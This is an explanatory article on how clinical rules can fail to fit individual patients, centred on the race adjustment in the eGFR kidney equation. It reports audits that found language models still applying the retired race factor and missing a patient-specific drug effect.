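# Can Clinical AI Tell When a Standard Medical Rule Does Not Fit the Patient?

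## How a medical rule can fail to fit a patient

Much of everyday medicine relies on standard rules, which are the equations, thresholds and guideline recommendations that clinicians apply by default. A laboratory computer uses an equation to estimate kidney function from a blood test, a nurse checks a reading against a cut-off, and a doctor prescribes the drug that a guideline recommends for the diagnosis. Researchers derived and tested each rule on particular groups of people, called its validation population, and a given patient may not resemble them.

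Clinicians increasingly meet these rules through decision aids, which are tools that turn patient data into a number, an alert or a recommendation. They include simple web calculators, prediction models trained on hospital records, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A mismatch is a difference between the patient and the validation population that makes a rule's output wrong or unsupported. A decision aid could respond to a mismatch with a flag (a statement that the rule may not apply to this patient, with the reason) or with abstention (giving no answer because the evidence does not support one). It could also show the usual number without any warning.

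### How researchers make a rule, and what its accuracy means

To build a risk score, researchers gather the records of patients whose outcomes they already know, pick predictors such as age and blood pressure, and fit an equation that converts the predictors into a probability. They check the equation first on the patients they built it from (internal validation) and then, ideally, on patients from another hospital, country or period (external validation), where performance usually drops. If the score holds up well enough, a professional society may write it into a guideline with a threshold, so that, for example, everyone above a 10% risk gets a biopsy. Few scores get that far. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease alone, and find that clinics routinely use very few published models.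 For treatment recommendations, a guideline panel weighs the pooled results of randomised trials.

Researchers mostly use two measures to test risk models. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the event.

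A model can still rank patients correctly by risk after its risk estimates have become inaccurate. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But at the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when only 2.8% died. A surgeon could still have used it to tell riskier patients from safer ones, but the risks it gave were by then, on average, nearly three times the actual death rate.

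Both measures are averages over everyone in the test, so they can hide wide variation. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model for death from Covid-19 in hospital, which researchers checked in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Overall, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. A hospital adopting the model could not have known in advance whether it would overestimate deaths fourfold or miss almost half of them. Even within a single dataset, one overall score can hide a group of people for whom the model does badly. Collins and colleagues therefore want developers to report accuracy separately by sex, ethnic group and other key subgroups.

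*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) concludes that an external validation supports claims about one population, in one facility, during one period. It recommends that each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and regularly afterwards. Such testing would have caught EuroSCORE's drift. But a flag is meant for unusual patients, and the testing would not necessarily help them in a hospital where the model is accurate on average.

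### Four kinds of mismatch

A rule can fail to fit in at least four ways:

1. The rule contains a wrong group adjustment. For years, standard kidney equations raised the estimate for any patient recorded as Black.
2. The measurement that goes into the rule is biased. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, can read too high in people with dark skin.
3. One threshold serves groups whose normal values differ. Healthy women tend to have less troponin in their blood than healthy men (it is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), so a single cut-off for heart attack can miss women.
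4. The patient lies outside the range that anyone studied. A trial that enrolled nobody over 75 gives no direct evidence about a woman of 88.

These failures need different remedies. A wrong adjustment or a badly placed threshold is an error in the rule itself, so a committee can correct it for everyone once someone finds it. A biased measurement is harder to catch at the bedside because the number looks ordinary. When a patient falls outside the range studied, there may be no correct answer to substitute, only weaker evidence from other people.

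Clinical trials often exclude many of the patients who have the condition being studied. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) cites a review of 214 drug trials in heart attack. Over 60% of them excluded patients older than 75, although more than half of heart attacks occur in that age group. Across 41 trials by the US National Institutes of Health, the average exclusion rate was 73%. Trials also often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, according to *GRADE equity guidelines 3*.

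### The same question in evidence-based medicine

Evidence-based medicine, the movement that since the 1990s has tried to base treatment on systematic research instead of individual opinion, also faces the problem that a trial's results may not apply to a particular patient. *Users' guides to the medical literature* (Dans, Dans and colleagues, 1998) explains how doctors can decide whether they do. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, apply almost the same question to AI tools: "Were patients like mine studied?"

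Guideline panels call this problem of fit "indirectness", a term from GRADE, which is a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question a panel wants to answer and the best available evidence. The mismatch may concern the patients, the treatment, the comparison or the outcome. If the mismatch is serious, the panel lowers its certainty rating.

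A mismatch between a patient and the people studied is usually not serious. Guyatt and colleagues advise that differences in age, ethnic background or other illnesses typically do not justify a lower rating of the evidence, because treatments seldom have truly different relative effects in different groups. *Clinical judgement & evidence-based medicine* makes the stronger claim that treatments which help some patients and harm others are extremely rare. *Randomised trials in context* sets out an opposing argument from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She holds that a successful trial shows only that the treatment worked for some of the people in it, and that concluding it will work in a different population takes further evidence of another kind.

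One of Guyatt and colleagues' cases shows what such evidence can look like. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. Then the omicron variant took over, and laboratory work showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. Nobody had run trials in patients with omicron, but the drugs were known to work by neutralising the virus, so the WHO panel issued strong recommendations against them.

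GRADE's relaxed default makes sense for relative effects. A drug that cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter may well do so in both old and young patients, even though that means 5 fewer strokes per 100 people whose risk was 20% and only 1 fewer per 100 whose risk was 4%. The default does not suit risk scores, oxygen readings or laboratory cut-offs, because these rely on absolute numbers, which are often inaccurate outside the setting where they were developed, as happened with EuroSCORE. A good decision aid would therefore usually not raise an alert when a woman is about to receive a drug tested mainly in men, unless there is some reason to expect a different effect, but it would much more readily flag a threshold based on men's blood values.

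### What a flag requires

To flag a mismatch, a person or a decision aid has to:

1. know whom researchers tested the rule on;
2. know the relevant facts about the patient;
3. compare the two;
4. judge whether the difference matters;
5. say what to do instead.

It is hard to tell whether a patient differs in important ways from the people on whom a rule was tested. The documents that clinicians read often don't describe the tested population. Rothwell reports on trials that led the National Institutes of Health to issue alerts to doctors. These trials had 31 eligibility criteria on average, of which the main trial report gave 63% and the alert only 19%. Patient records contain errors too. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and a list of characteristics can mislead. In two stroke-prevention trials of the blood thinner warfarin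 described by Rothwell, the patients looked fairly alike on paper apart from their heart rhythm, yet bleeding inside the skull was 19 times more frequent in one trial than in the other, even after adjustment for the recorded differences. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research, has noted that there is much less data on which differences matter than on the sources of bias within trials.

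The three main types of decision aid are not equally equipped for this work.

| Step | Fixed calculator | Trained prediction model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the tested population | Only if its makers add a note | Has absorbed patterns from its training patients, but holds no description of them | Can recall or look up published descriptions |
| Know the patient | Only the boxes on the form | Only the variables its developers chose | Anything in the record or the question, including free text |
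| Compare | Only limits that its makers programmed, such as an age range | Can measure statistical distance from the training data, if developers add that check | Can compare in words |
| Judge whether it matters | No | Not from distance alone, since an unusual patient may still get an accurate prediction | Can try, from general medical knowledge |
| Say what to do instead | A fixed message at most | No | Can propose an alternative |

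Users may be unable to see how a trained model depends on its data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched cases on factors such as scanner model and order priority. The model had apparently learned much more about the hospital than about hip fractures, and a clinic with different scanners could not have discovered this from the model's output.

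Only a language model can attempt all five steps, but Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, give some reason to doubt that it does. They used a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart disease and swollen feet. The drug diltiazem was causing her swelling, which her doctors had been treating with another drug, furosemide. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers from medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide, which is reasonable for heart failure in general but was wrong for her. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare also missed the connection between diltiazem and the swelling, although the question included every fact they needed.

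The researchers' other test involved a patient who had a gene variant but no diagnosis of cystic fibrosis, and who had recovered from pancreatitis on ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the official drug label and asked it to check a proposed answer that the drug would be ineffective for her. It accepted the answer, as did the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro Preview. When the researchers attached the published case report, Gemini correctly judged the drug effective, with low certainty, and still rejected it for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. The trouble may therefore lie in missing information, since the model could reason about the exception once it had a text that mentioned one. The researchers picked these single cases to make an argument, so the cases don't show how often such failures occur.

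### The arithmetic of false alarms

Two numbers describe how accurately a decision aid flags patients whom a rule does not fit. Sensitivity is the share of these patients that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other patients that it leaves unflagged. Flagging more readily raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC summarises this trade-off across all possible flagging thresholds.

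Say that 2% of encounters involve a mismatch, and that the flag has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 encounters, 20 involve a mismatch, and the aid flags 16 of them. The other 980 do not, but the aid wrongly flags 5% of those, which is 49. The clinician sees 65 flags, of which 16 are right:

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25

About one flag in four is correct, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity look respectable. Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 29%, while raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 62%. If the same tool were used where mismatches made up 10% of encounters, 64% of its flags would be correct.

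Clinicians often override warnings of this quality. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates of 49% to 96%. To learn why, they studied about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They found more support for overload, in which people who receive too many uninformative alerts stop sorting the useful ones from the rest. The likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder dropped by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by a further 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The data did not support the other theory, that people stop noticing an alert as its novelty wears off, although that test covered only six new reminders.

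That finding about repeats is a problem for mismatch flags. A patient's skin colour does not change between appointments, so a crudely built flag would fire at every visit, even after the doctor knew about the mismatch. Overriding the flag in such a case is not a lapse, since the clinician may already know about the exception. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists this among the legitimate reasons for dismissing an alert.

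*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 staff at one Boston hospital. Doctors complained of pop-ups that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient, and after enough of these they overrode most alerts, including good ones. They would tolerate false alarms about serious dangers, but not about everything. The hospital's safety leaders worried more about alerts that fail to fire, and a member of the information systems team considered 20% acceptance "a really good" result. The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired at most two a month.

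Some alerts apply a standard rule that does not fit the patient. Khan and Schnipper give the example of a patient with severe heart failure whose blood pressure may always be around 90/50. A sepsis alert with a fixed blood-pressure threshold can go off for that patient day after day, so they suggest letting the clinician change the threshold for that one patient.

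## The race adjustment in the kidney function equation

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute, and it is the best single measure of how well they work. To measure it, a clinic injects a substance that leaves the body through the kidneys, such as iohexol, and takes repeated blood or urine samples to measure how quickly it disappears. This is too slow and expensive for routine use, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level in the blood suggests that they are filtering poorly. Laboratories report the estimated GFR (eGFR) in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size (1.73 m² of surface area). A healthy young adult usually has an eGFR above 90, and a value that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease.

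The level of creatinine in the blood also depends on how much a person's muscles produce. A muscular man produces more than a frail one, so his level is higher even if their kidneys work equally well. The equations use age and sex as rough stand-ins for muscle mass, and for about twenty years the American ones used race too.

### How race entered the equation

*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the equation back to a widely used 1976 formula, which was based on 249 hospitalised Canadian men of unstated race. The formula's main successor came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) Study, which tested low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control in people with kidney disease. The MDRD researchers fitted an equation to data from 1,070 of these patients and tested it on another 558 (*A more accurate method to estimate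 glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine*, 1999). They kept six predictors: creatinine, age, sex, two other blood measurements, and whether the patient was Black. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black patients had a higher measured GFR. A simpler version with four predictors multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.21.

The researchers justified the race term by citing earlier studies that they said showed that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues consider those studies weak because they used convenience samples and did not measure muscle with a validated method. The researchers' own racial categories were also crude. Study staff assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 others as White. A national survey of 18,723 people had also found higher creatinine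 in Black Americans, so the average difference was probably real, but nobody knew what caused it.

The MDRD equation also fit some patients poorly for a reason unrelated to race. Everyone in the study had kidney disease, and in people with healthier kidneys (an eGFR of 60 or more) the equation underestimated GFR by a median of 10.6. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group with US government funding, published a replacement that cut this error to 3.5. The new equation was based on 8,254 people from ten studies, some with kidney disease and some without. The group kept a race term, now 1.159, because measured GFR in Black participants averaged 15.9% higher than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

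About 1,800 of the roughly 2,600 Black participants came from a single study of Black Americans with high blood pressure. That study included nobody with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney disease, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000 a year. Laboratories nevertheless applied the factor to every Black patient. According to Mohottige and colleagues, the equation with the factor performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe. If Black people everywhere shared a trait that raised their creatinine, the factor should have worked in these populations too.

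### The 2009 and 2021 formulas

The 2009 CKD-EPI equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (SCr/κ)^b × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's kidney research institute, gives the 2021 equation:

eGFR = 142 × (SCr/κ)^b × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

The symbols mean the following:

- SCr is the creatinine level in the blood, in mg/dL.
- κ is a reference level of creatinine, 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men.
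- b is an exponent that sets how steeply eGFR falls as creatinine rises. When creatinine is above κ, b is −1.209 in the 2009 equation and −1.200 in the 2021 one. At or below κ the slope is gentler: b was −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men in 2009, and became −0.241 and −0.302 in 2021.
- Age is in years.

CKD-EPI produced the 2021 equation by fitting the same type of regression to data from the same 8,254 people, but leaving out race. The new line runs between the lines for Black and non-Black participants, and its exact position depends on the share of participants who were Black, which was 31.5%. When the researchers varied that share from 0 to 100%, the error within each group changed, but the difference in error between the groups did not.

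Some hospitals had already made a cruder change by deleting the factor of 1.159 from the 2009 equation, which lowered Black patients' results by applying the same formula to them as to everyone else. After weighing the options for ten months, a task force of the two main US kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

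### One patient at the transplant cut-off

Consider a man of 55 with a steady creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL. Dividing by κ gives 3.7/0.9 = 4.11. The 2009 equation without the race factor then gives:

141 × 4.11^(−1.209) × 0.993^55 = 141 × 0.1810 × 0.6795 ≈ 17.3

If his record lists him as Black, the result is 17.3 × 1.159 ≈ 20.1. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1833 × 0.7103 ≈ 18.5 whatever his race.

US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when they begin dialysis or when their eGFR falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, this man's blood sample would have qualified him if his record listed him as White, but not if it listed him as Black. A 55-year-old man who was not listed as Black reached the cut-off at a creatinine of about 3.3, while one who was listed as Black had to become sicker, reaching it at just over 3.7. Under the 2021 equation, both reach it at about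 3.5.

His old result was so close to the cutoff that rounding the age factor could change which side he fell on. To four decimal places, the 2009 age factor is 0.9929, which gives him a result of 19.99.

### Accuracy moved in opposite directions

NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* compares the equations with measured GFR in 4,050 people whose data were not used to build them. The errors below are medians, in the same units as eGFR.

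| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2012, cystatin C | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

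Refitting the equation without race changed the typical estimate for Black participants from too high to too low by about the same amount. For everyone else, the typical estimate went from almost unbiased to 3.9 too high. The difference in typical error between the groups therefore grew from 3.2 to 7.6. But the share of estimates within 30% of the truth rose by two percentage points for Black participants and fell by three for the others, which left the groups nearly equal on that measure. Deleting the race factor without refitting would have been worse for Black participants, making their estimates 7.1 too low.

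Both sides of the dispute over the change can find support in these figures. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recall that some critics called the removal an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable had never had scientific merit. Critics of the removal can point to a study of 1,248 US kidney patients, in which leaving out race and ancestry produced systematic errors that persisted after researchers accounted for many other influences on creatinine. An, Mokwatsi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, suggest that separate creatinine equations for Black and non-Black people may be worth testing. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation without its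 Black factor, on the grounds that relatively few Black people live in Europe. This keeps the more accurate version for most Europeans but may give Black Europeans estimates that are too low.

The race term gave some information about averages in American data, but none about an individual patient's muscle or diet. Its errors affected a group that already had much higher rates of kidney failure. An estimate that is too high can delay a diagnosis or a transplant, while one that is too low can keep a patient from getting a drug or disqualify a willing kidney donor. Neither creatinine equation avoids both problems, which is a good reason to use a better marker.

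### What happened to diagnosis, referral and transplants

James Diao, Arjun Manrai and colleagues forecast the effect of deleting the race factor from the old equation, a cruder change than adopting the 2021 equation. According to Harvard Medical School, they recalculated eGFR for more than 9,500 Black participants in a national health survey and projected nearly a million new diagnoses, which would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. Up to 14,000 more people would qualify for a transplant, but up to 560,000 would no longer be able to donate a kidney. With the 2021 equation, the estimated share of Black adults with the disease rises from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 600,000 people. A larger group, about 3 million non-Black adults, no longer meets the definition.

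Reclassifying a patient's kidney disease does not necessarily change their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* covers more than 547,000 patients in one Californian health system, which switched equations in December 2021. In the nearly two years after the switch, referrals and visits to kidney specialists did not change, either for Black patients or overall. Marika Cusick, who led the study, notes that doctors do not base decisions on eGFR alone. A shift of a few units in eGFR also leaves most patients on the same side of any threshold.

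Transplant waiting time is different because a rule ties it directly to eGFR. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned race-based eGFR from 27 July 2022. From January 2023, it gave transplant centres a year to find Black patients whom the old equation had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, which reports a national study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The waiting-time changes were associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to the American Kidney Fund. The study was not a randomised trial, but it is the best evidence that correcting the equation led to more people getting a kidney.

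Obayemi and colleagues studied the backdating at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. Of 274 Black patients identified as candidates for backdating, only 109 received it. They gained 2.7 years of waiting time on average, and one gained 21 years. Of the rest, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

The other 104 lacked the right laboratory records. To qualify, a patient needed an old blood test on which eGFR was above 20 with the race factor and 20 or below without it. An emergency department, a family doctor or a commercial laboratory may hold that result in records the transplant centre cannot see. Two other centres had backdated 26% and 54% of their candidates. The centres knew what was wrong with the rule and had a list of the people it might have harmed, but many patients still went without a correction because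 an old test result was missing. The researchers conclude that changing the policy was not enough, and they propose staff who would help patients track down old results.

### Whom the race-free equation does not fit

The 2021 equation still uses age and sex as a proxy for muscle mass, so it can be badly wrong for anyone with unusually high or low muscle mass. Suppose the 55-year-old man loses a leg, and with it a fifth of his muscle. If his creatinine falls in proportion, from 3.7 to just under 3.0, his eGFR rises from 18.5 to about 24 although his kidneys have not changed. At that eGFR, he no longer qualifies to start waiting for a transplant. This 31% error is about twice the size of the old race adjustment. Tufts Medicine's *Estimating Equations* warns of the same problem in people who have lost muscle during a severe illness. A bodybuilder's eGFR may instead be too low, suggesting kidney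 disease that isn't there.

Mohottige and colleagues list other factors that affect creatinine, including pregnancy, a high-protein diet and gender-affirming hormones. The antibiotic trimethoprim raises creatinine without affecting filtration, because it blocks one of the ways the kidneys excrete it.

The equation also assumes that creatinine is stable. If a patient's kidneys suddenly fail, creatinine takes days to build up, so an eGFR from the first morning may look almost normal. The studies behind the 2021 equation enrolled outpatients without other serious illnesses, so its accuracy in an intensive care unit is unknown. Only 41 of the 8,254 people whose data produced the equation were over 80. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the studies behind eGFR equations typically did not include people with cancer.

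The equation also works better in some populations than in others. An and colleagues compared estimates based on creatinine alone with those based on creatinine and a second marker, cystatin C. In a US survey, using creatinine alone moved 24.5% of 1,760 Black participants to a worse stage of kidney disease, compared with 13.1% of 7,931 other participants. Among healthy South Africans in their twenties, fewer than 5% of either group moved to a worse stage. Because the study compared two estimates, it cannot establish which was right for a given person, but it shows that the choice of blood test matters much more for some groups than for others.

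In the Netherlands, switching equations reversed which ethnic groups had the higher average eGFR. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports that participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin averaged 3 to 5 units above people without African ancestry under the 2009 equation, but 9 to 10 units below them under the 2021 equation, which omits race. Only measured GFR can resolve such differences. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* describes how researchers in northern India measured GFR in 412 people after early data suggested that the 2009 equation overestimated it in Indians.

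A laboratory's computer usually receives only the patient's creatinine, age and sex, so it cannot flag a missing leg or a pregnancy, even if the patient's record mentions it.

### When cystatin C or a measured GFR helps

Cystatin C is a small protein that the kidneys also filter out of the blood. Its level depends much less on muscle and diet than creatinine does, and the 2012 equation for it never needed a race term. In the comparison with measured GFR it had almost no bias in either group, but individual estimates were no more precise than those from creatinine. Combining the two markers works better, because each has its own sources of error and these partly cancel out. NIDDK gives the combined 2021 equation, which for a man with both markers above their reference levels becomes:

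eGFR = 135 × (SCr/0.9)^(−0.544) × (Scys/0.8)^(−0.778) × 0.9961^age

Here Scys is cystatin C in mg/L. NIDDK recommends using both markers whenever possible, especially near a cut-off for a decision such as transplant evaluation. If something has distorted one marker, it may be better to use the other alone. Cystatin C alone would suit the man who lost a leg. Creatinine alone may be better for a heavy smoker with chronic inflammation, because a Dutch study cited by An and colleagues linked both smoking and signs of inflammation to higher cystatin C. An and colleagues also note that many laboratories do not offer the cystatin C test and some insurers do not pay for it.

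A measured GFR is worth doing when both markers are unreliable, or when they disagree and a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when a healthy person offers to donate a kidney. While creatinine is rising or falling quickly, neither equation is reliable, so doctors have to follow repeated tests and urine output instead.

### What a correct flag would say

A flag is worthwhile for the man of 55 because his estimate is close to an important cut-off. About 87% of estimates from the 2021 equation fall within 30% of measured GFR, so an estimate of 18.5 usually means a true value between 14 and 26. Even this range is uncertain for him if he is Black, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the validation data had a measured GFR below 30. A cystatin C test would narrow the range. At his age and creatinine level, the equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C gives an eGFR of 20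 when cystatin C is about 2.6 mg/L, and a lower eGFR when cystatin C is higher.

A decision aid that still applied the 1.159 factor, whether an old calculator or a language model repeating an old textbook, would put him at 20.1 if he is Black and leave him off the list. A good one would write something like this:

> His eGFR is 18.5, based on creatinine alone (2021 CKD-EPI equation, no race adjustment). This is below the transplant cut-off of 20, but his true GFR could be from about 14 to 26. I recommend referring him for transplant evaluation now and measuring cystatin C. A cystatin C level above about 2.6 mg/L would support a GFR below 20. If he has lost a limb or a lot of muscle, 18.5 is probably too high, so I recommend using cystatin C alone. If he is Black, I recommend looking for older creatinine results between about 3.3 and 3.7 mg/dL, because the old equation may have delayed his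 listing and he may be owed waiting time.

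## Whether language models still apply retired race adjustments

About two years after US kidney specialists adopted the race-free equation, Omiye and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots still gave race-based answers. They put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. Some questions were about calculating eGFR or lung capacity, and others tested for false beliefs, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026), which reviews such audits, reports that every chatbot produced some debunked race-based medicine and that the answers changed from one run to the next. Both OpenAI models sometimes included race in the eGFR calculation even when the question did not mention it. Race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question mentioned a Black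 patient.

All four chatbots are long out of date, and five runs per question are too few to show how often a fault occurs. Most of the questions asked for an explanation, but a clinician with a patient usually wants a number.

### Recovering a hidden race factor

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, tested the numbers. They fitted a simple formula that imitates a language model's answers and then read the race factor off the formula. The kidney experiment had three steps:

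1. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients, giving each one a random age, sex, creatinine level and race (White or Black).
2. They described each patient in a short phrase, such as "58 year old White female, serum creatinine 0.8 mg/dL", and asked three models for the eGFR. The prompt told the models to reply with the number alone.
3. For each model, they fitted a regression to the 20,000 answers, using the form of the CKD-EPI equation with its old race term included.

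Taking logarithms turns the equation's multiplications into additions, so that ordinary linear regression can estimate every part of it:

log eGFR = log μ + β₁ log min(SCr/κ, 1) + β₂ log max(SCr/κ, 1) + age × log γ + log δ [if female] + log ε [if Black]

SCr and κ mean the same as before, and the two creatinine terms cover levels below and above κ. The key number is ε, the factor by which the model multiplies a Black patient's result. If ε is 1, race makes no difference on average. The researchers assigned race at random, so Black and White patients were otherwise alike on average, and any systematic gap between their results must come from the word "Black" or "White" in the prompt.

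The table gives the factor for each model. The last two columns show the results of applying the fitted formulas to the man from the previous section, who is 55, has a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL and can start waiting for a transplant at an eGFR of 20.

| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients (95% confidence interval) | His eGFR if White | His eGFR if Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation (retired) | 1.159 (1.144–1.170) | 17.3 | 20.1 |
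| 2021 equation (current) | none | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1.153 (1.149–1.158) | 22.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 1.227 (1.224–1.230) | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 version | 1.008 (1.005–1.010) | 14.6 | 14.7 |

GPT-4 reproduced the retired race factor almost exactly, while Gemini had almost no race factor. Claude's factor was larger than any the CKD-EPI equation ever used, and closer to the 1.21 in the older MDRD equation. A test prompt printed in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) still includes an instruction to use the MDRD equation "for Blacks" if the patient is Black.

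Race was not the only source of error. The formulas fitted to GPT-4's and Claude's answers put this man above the transplant cut-off whatever his race, while Gemini's puts him about four units too low. Across all the simulated patients, GPT-4's estimates averaged 112 and Claude's 109, while the two CKD-EPI equations averaged 93 and 97. Because the typical simulated patient had healthy kidneys, the fitted formulas are only a rough guide to how the models would answer for someone as ill as this man. Still, an audit of the race factor alone would have passed Gemini, despite its large error for him.

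### Reciting a rule and applying it

A model can correctly answer that the current 2021 equation leaves out race and still give Black patients higher estimates. When it produces a quick number, nothing forces it to apply the rule it would state if asked. Omiye and colleagues mainly tested which rule models state, while Han and colleagues tested which rule they apply.

A single estimate will rarely reveal that a model used a retired equation. Han and colleagues print three example replies for the White woman of 58 with a creatinine of 0.8: 81.53, 85.35 and 81.27. The second matches the 2021 equation. The other two match the retired 2009 equation, which gives 81.27, or 81.53 if its constant for women is rounded to 144. A doctor would have no reason to question either, because all three are ordinary results for her age. If her record listed her as Black, the 2009 equation would give about 94,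 which also looks ordinary. The race factor becomes visible only when someone compares answers for many patients, or asks about the same patient twice and changes only the race.

The prompt may have made the models look worse than they would in practice, since it did not let them show their working. A model that writes out the 2021 formula, or runs it as code, cannot apply a hidden race adjustment, and a reader can check which equation it chose. The results apply to quick estimates, which a busy clinician might ask for.

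### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this regression on a model from 2025 or 2026, so whether today's strongest models still apply a kidney race factor is an open question. Repeating it would be inexpensive because Han and colleagues have released their code and data. A sample of 200 patients would widen the margin of error about tenfold, to roughly ±0.045 for a model like GPT-4, but would still be enough to distinguish a factor of 1.15 from no factor.

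The closest follow-up to Omiye and colleagues' questions, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, is also old, dating from 2024. It reports putting the same nine questions to Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2's answer on lung capacity contained no inappropriate race-based content, but some of the behaviours that Omiye and colleagues had described still appeared in other answers.

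Audits of more recent models have measured other things. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared diagnostic accuracy across racial groups and found no significant differences for GPT-5 given text alone, and a few small ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 2026 pain audit tested whether a patient's race or sex changes how models manage pain. A model could do well on both tests and still multiply a Black patient's eGFR by 1.159, because neither requires it to calculate an eGFR.

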